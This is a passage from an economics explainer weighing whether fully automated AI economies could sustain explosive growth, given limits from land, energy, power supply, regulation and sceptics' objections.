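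The dispute is partly about timing. Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas his critics asked how quickly today's chip industry could reach that point. One reader suggested that only production of the most advanced chips would be hard to expand, because it depends on specialized lithography machines. Larger, older designs might be much easier to mass-produce.

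Growth also depends on how much computing a machine worker needs. Binder's central estimate is the same $10^{15}$ operations per second that Erdil and Besiroglu use, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central estimate, the hardware to replace one worker costs about 3,300 dollars. If a machine worker needed a hundred times more computing, the hardware would cost 330,000 dollars, nearly five times the 70,000 dollars he assumes a worker earns in a year. His more pessimistic case covers only a tenfold increase in the cost of both robots and computing, which lowers growth in the emergency case to 0.46. He agreed that a thousandfold increase could slow growth severely, but expected better software and hardware to bring the cost down quickly.

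### Would better production methods speed up growth?

Holding production methods constant biases estimates of the maximum growth rate downward. An economy can always keep its old methods, so having more methods to choose from cannot lower that rate.

The methods in the 2017 tables suit a world where labor is expensive and capital is cheap. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) considers a world where robot labor is cheap and companies no longer need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these is the improvement Binder trusts most, and it raises growth in the emergency case from 0.68 to 0.88, with construction delays included.

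Companies could also build machines that wear out sooner but cost less. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of that time. Companies could also save capital by copying older factories, which used more workers and less machinery for the same output. Binder calculates that the Von Neumann growth rate of US industry has more than halved since 1947. Factories that combine 1947 methods with robot workers could therefore help an automated economy grow faster than modern factories would.

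Combining these changes, he estimates a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The upper part of this range is speculative because the estimates of how cheap short-lived equipment could become are guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements.

Power supply might improve even more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026), Binder calculates that a solar plant built with current methods takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. That is much longer than for the other sectors he lists, and it alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. He then designs a solar power system with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Even with storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometers, it could take only about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. When he includes the factories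 and production delays, the energy supply could double in 16 days. Nobody has built such a system, and known reserves of iodine and cesium would run short at about 100 terawatts, though other designs might not need these elements.

Other errors push the estimates upward. Binder did not recalculate resource depletion for the faster production methods, which would use up good deposits sooner. The tables also reflect industry's current sites, many of them chosen for their ports, water or nearby power lines, and new sites may be worse. These problems matter little for the first doubling or two but could become large later. On balance, today's methods probably give too low an estimate of how fast a mature automated economy could grow at first. They are a much weaker guide to how long it could keep growing that fast, and they give no evidence on whether full automation will happen or whether people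 would choose to invest on that scale.

### Slow supply and fixed supply

Power supply already limits the growth of AI. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects about 1,000 by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is about 16% growth a year, roughly China's pace during its industrial boom. The IEA expects total electricity use to grow 3.6% a year, from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centers would use only 3% of the total in 2030.

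Demand for computing could grow faster than this if the supply of power allowed it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by data centers that specialize in AI rose by 50% in 2025. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports plans for 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and describes power grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips. Running constantly, those sites alone would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, most of the projected increase. Yet in June 2026, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* left the forecast for 2030 close to the one made a year earlier because of supply chain shortages, including gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging.

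Mining, power supply and construction expand slowly, but they are not fixed, because investment can add more of each. For example, a power transformer takes about three months to make, by Binder's figures. Buyers wait years for one, but they spend the rest of that time in a queue that more factories would shorten.

Slow growth in power supply limits how fast the economy can grow, while a fixed supply also limits how large it can become at a given level of efficiency. Suppose output depends on electricity, and the output from each kilowatt-hour rises by 2% a year. If power supply can grow by at most 15% a year, output can grow by about 17% a year and multiply 24-fold in 20 years. If power supply is fixed, output can grow by only 2% a year and rises by less than half over the same period.

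A temporary shortage and a permanent limit can look alike for several years, because both raise the price of the scarce input and give its owners unusually high returns. The nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall called these returns quasi-rents when the shortage is temporary. Data center companies competing for grid connections today are paying quasi-rents, so their electricity bills are poor evidence of the share of income that fixed factors would earn in a fully automated economy.

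Robots would not necessarily remove these delays, because some come from rules rather than a shortage of equipment. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide. Better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. Binder's later estimates assume that advanced AI eliminates all the time companies now spend on permits and other regulation. If governments kept today's procedures, power supply could hold growth below 30% a year for a long time, even with plenty of land, sunlight and robot labor.

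## Do the sceptics' objections defeat the case for explosive growth?

Few critics of the explosive growth forecasts deny that AI could speed up growth. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond thinks the acceleration could be "quite dramatic" but expects it to be temporary. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, even with cheap fusion power. Natural resources are only a small part of his case, which is mostly about research, consumer demand and institutions.

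### Limits that eventually end growth

Another century of 3.5% growth would make the world economy about 30 times as large. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there were not enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to support that. Hammond infers that if 3% growth is already so hard to maintain, much faster growth is even less plausible.

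Morris himself drew a different conclusion. He expects changes in the next century as profound as those at the end of the ice age, when hunter-gatherers could not have expanded their economy thirtyfold by hunting more and had to become farmers. He also thinks growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, though with declines that sometimes lasted centuries.

He is right about some resources. Oil and copper ore would run out long before the economy had grown thirtyfold, though sunlight would not. At 30% growth, the switch away from scarce resources would have to happen in 13 years instead of a century. That is extremely fast, but most of the switch would consist of building new things differently, since everything standing today would be only about 3% of an economy 30 times as large.

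Hammond's main theoretical objection is that growth in these models eventually stops without technical progress if the returns to accumulable inputs fall even slightly short of constant. Fixed land does make them fall short, but in the earlier example with a fixed share of 5%, output grew about 16,000-fold before growth stopped. Hammond also expects the returns to research to trend toward zero as machine researchers multiply. But at that fixed share, those returns could fall from 0.32 to 0.05 before technical progress stopped accelerating.

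His objection about the pace of technological progress is harder to answer. Citing the economist Thomas Philippon, he argues that technology improves by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If it rose each year by 1% of today's level, an automated economy with a fixed-factor share of 5% could at first sustain growth of 20%, but only 10% a century later, when technology had doubled. However, Philippon's evidence comes from economies with human researchers, and a growing number of machine researchers might raise the yearly gain.

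Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, solar panels would have to cover all of the Earth's land in less than 350 years. Vinding concludes that growth rates must fall to nearly zero soon on a cosmic timescale. But he concedes that growth could first become much faster than it was in the 1960s. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach the same limit in about 30 years.

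Vinding has separate reasons for doubting that growth will explode at all. World growth fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3% after the economy had doubled three more times, a decline he considers unprecedented. However, slower population growth can explain much of that decline and would no longer hold back an automated economy. He also points out that electric motors are already about 90% efficient, so they can't improve much. This limits resource-augmenting technology, but an automated economy could still grow for years by building more motors.

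His most relevant objection is that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become bottlenecks. This is a good argument against an explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker one against full automation, because machines would then also build the chip factories and power plants. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, chip production would need only a small part of the physical capital in an economy built to grow fast.

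How long the fast growth has to last also matters. In his referee report on Davidson's work, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones calls 30% annual growth very unlikely. He calculates that a century of it would make people 250 billion times as rich, but he finds a decade more plausible. Davidson agrees that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, though Earth's physical limits would allow more than a decade of it.

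Davidson also notes that bacteria can double every ten minutes under ideal conditions, which supports his claim that complex systems can grow very fast. But those conditions include plenty of food, so the example doesn't show how soon a fixed supply would end the growth.

### New bottlenecks and the 40% base rate

History gives some reason to expect a new bottleneck before growth reaches 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu count the slowdown in population growth as one bottleneck during the roughly thirtyfold acceleration in growth since farming began. Going from 3% to 30% would be a further tenfold acceleration.

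To estimate the chance of another bottleneck along the way, they use a version of Laplace's rule, which infers the probability of an event from how often it has happened so far. If something has happened $n$ times over a stretch $T$, the probability that it happens at least once over a further stretch $t$ is

$$1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^n.$$

With one bottleneck in the past 1.5 orders of magnitude, the rule gives a probability of $1 - 1.5/2.5$, or 40%, of at least one more in the next order of magnitude. If we knew that bottlenecks occurred on average once every 1.5 orders of magnitude, the probability would be 49%. The rule gives a lower figure because it allows for uncertainty about that average.

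The probability depends on how we count. If growth accelerated from 0.03% to 3%, a rise of two orders of magnitude, the probability is 33%. If it started at 0.003%, the probability is 25%. Counting the shortage of land in farming societies as a second bottleneck raises the original 40% to 64%.

Benjamin Jones makes a similar complaint about Davidson's argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. Ancient growth was close to zero, so the ratio of modern to ancient growth could be almost anything, but the increase of about three percentage points is well established. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. That is a fair reply to someone who rules out 30% growth altogether, but it doesn't make the ratios more reliable.

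A bigger problem with using the 40% here is that it covers bottlenecks of every kind. The one bottleneck Erdil and Besiroglu count was a shortage of people, which full automation would remove. Land and energy are only some of the things that could become the next bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu think such inputs are "unlikely" to block explosive growth and put the probability substantially below 40%. They point to the physical room for expansion, and they think returns to accumulable inputs are well above the 0.68 that accelerating growth requires. Even if they are wrong about returns, cheap machine workers could push growth above 30% for some time. They also consider whether machines and buildings would take too long to build, and note that China has grown by about 15% in a single year, half the rate that explosive growth requires.

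The weak point in this reasoning is complementarity. They mention that machines and land might be strong complements but don't estimate how strong. In the earlier simulations with an elasticity of 0.5, growth became explosive only if machine workers were very cheap, and then only briefly. If complementarity is that strong, their conclusion depends on machine workers being cheap.

Fixed factors are one of nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu consider. They rate five as unlikely to block explosive growth and four as very unlikely, but give explosive growth this century only about a 50% chance overall, assuming AI can do most or all tasks. These judgments are compatible because several small chances of a block could add up to a large one. For example, if each of the five had a 12% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the four had a 3% chance, and all were independent, explosive growth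 would have a 47% chance.

They argue that the objections are not independent, because AI that is good enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, which would raise the odds of explosive growth. The argument is less convincing for land, because intelligence cannot increase its area, though AI might find ways to use less of it.

Davidson puts the probability that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%. The bottlenecks he considers include regulation, slow experiments and the time people need to adjust. He says he spent very little time on the question.

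### More copies or higher income per person?

Hammond argues that accumulating inputs generally raises total output but not output per person in the long run. If a second Earth appeared with the same number of people, farms and factories, for example, world output would double but nobody would be richer. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in the objection, especially if AI can't speed up research.

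Whether people become richer depends on whether the population grows along with the machines. Suppose people and machines both increase 100-fold on the same land, with a fixed-factor share of 5%. Output rises 79-fold, so output per person falls by 21%. If machines, including those that do human work, increase 100-fold but the population stays the same, output still rises 79-fold, and so does output per person. Hammond's rule describes economies that need human workers, so it does not apply to full automation.

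But people still have to want the extra output. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. More of them would not get anyone to work faster, and they could make traffic worse. Faster travel would require inventing a new kind of vehicle. His example is partly about a fixed factor, the limited room for roads in cities, and partly about the difference between more products and better ones.

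Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rich already consume far more than everyone else without any new technology. Davidson gave Jones a numerical version of this argument. World output per person averages about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would require a 100-fold increase in output, which takes 18 years at 30% annual growth.

Davidson thinks making each person much richer would need little new infrastructure, which is hard to believe, because people who spend a million dollars a year tend to have large houses and fly a lot. Some of what they buy also can't be copied, such as a house on a particular stretch of coast. Erdil and Besiroglu say that resource constraints are no tighter when the economy makes each person richer than when it supports more people. That may be true of steel and electricity, but not of the best locations.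 Jones adds that many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he sees no argument that AI would solve those problems.

World output could also grow by 30% a year without any increase in consumption, because output includes investment. Suppose consumption stays at 75 units while investment starts at 25 and grows by 50% a year. Total output grows by 31% in the fifth year. Hammond expects such an economy to end in overproduction, as with China's ghost cities. This is a reasonable worry about private investors, who eventually need customers, but governments competing for military power might keep investing anyway.

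In *Comments on GWP Growth*, another referee report on Davidson's work, the economist Anton Korinek raises a problem more closely tied to fixed factors. He imagines humans and AI systems living on separate islands, with the humans selling oil and buying AI services. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year, but AI services are only a small part of what humans consume, and energy becomes more and more expensive for them. Statistics that count only human consumption and investment could then show stagnation or even decline. Korinek calls this one of his central scenarios.

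The loss could be large. If households spend 10% of their income on energy and its price rises fivefold, their usual purchases cost 40% more. People who own oil fields or sites for power plants would gain from the higher price. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu likewise says that wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to live on, while owners of capital earn very large incomes. So fixed factors could keep many people from becoming richer even if they slowed the growth of machines only a little.

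### Permits, zoning and environmental law

People can legally use much less land and energy than physically exists. Zoning may reserve a site for houses, environmental law may protect a desert, and a power plant may have to wait years for permits. According to *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of the economist's essay, most problems in housing come from land-use policy, and regulation could prevent AI from raising productivity much in energy. Dourado once expected the internet to break up the real estate agents' cartel, but it didn't.

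A legal limit affects growth just as a physical one does, as long as the law stays the same. If the law allows energy production and industrial land only to double, and the economy doesn't use them more efficiently, output can grow by 30% a year for less than three years instead of 18.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they mostly discuss rules on AI itself. They expect such rules to work about as imperfectly as nuclear arms control, because countries would have so much to gain from breaking them. For example, England tried to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got around the bans. AI should also become harder to control as training gets cheaper.

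These arguments are much weaker for land and energy. A government can easily find a power plant or a mine, and better software does not make either easier to hide. Governments have restricted nuclear power for decades despite its economic value. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it a poor comparison for AI regulation, but it is a good one for regulation of land and energy.

Davidson replies that countries would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks and that one country doing so would be enough. But that country's size matters. Suppose its economy grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World growth passes 30% when the country produces about 57% of world output. A country that starts with 20% of world output reaches that share in about four and a half years, after growing sixfold. One that starts with 2% takes 11 years and must grow about 90-fold, so it could run out of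 land first unless it can build abroad.

Davidson's reply therefore works for a country the size of the United States or China, but less well for a small one with permissive laws. Other countries might copy a small country that succeeds, although Benjamin Jones expects workers and owners of older businesses to resist changes that make their skills or assets worthless. Owners of sites that already have permits would also have a reason to resist, because scarcity raises their rents.

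Hammond goes further, arguing that explosive growth would require massive violations of property rights and a change of institutions. Legal limits are probably the most serious of the land and energy obstacles to 30% growth. But they depend on political choices, which could change quickly if a rival country began to pull ahead.

### Objections that are really about automation

Some economists mention natural resources while arguing mainly about labor. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. But the post mostly summarizes a 2026 paper by Charles Jones about "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Computers today are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early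 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

This is good evidence that automating some tasks need not raise growth. It is much weaker evidence about full automation. The post concedes that full automation could bring very large gains but describes it as hard to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also identifies slow-growing human labor as the main drag on growth in such models. In his 2021 review, Benjamin Jones doubted that machine learning was anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions. That judgment is now out of date for much office work and research, though less so for physical work.

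Charles Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labor, which he assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. Benjamin Jones estimated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise output by 50%, and Davidson replied that output would quadruple. The formula for the ceiling on output gives all three results when different elasticities of substitution are used. The table uses the same elasticities for full automation, where only the fixed factors' 5% share remains scarce.

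| Elasticity of substitution | Highest output if half of inputs stay scarce | Highest output if only 5% stay scarce |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 1.19 times present output | 2.1 times |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 400 |

The elasticity between tasks may differ from the elasticity between machines and land, so the last column is only an illustration. At an elasticity of 0.67, it makes an enormous difference whether machines can take over the remaining work. At 0.20, land and energy alone would stop output from growing soon after it had doubled, unless technology made them more productive. Economists who believe that weak links limit output this much could therefore accept full automation and still doubt explosive growth, but they would need evidence that land and energy are such links.
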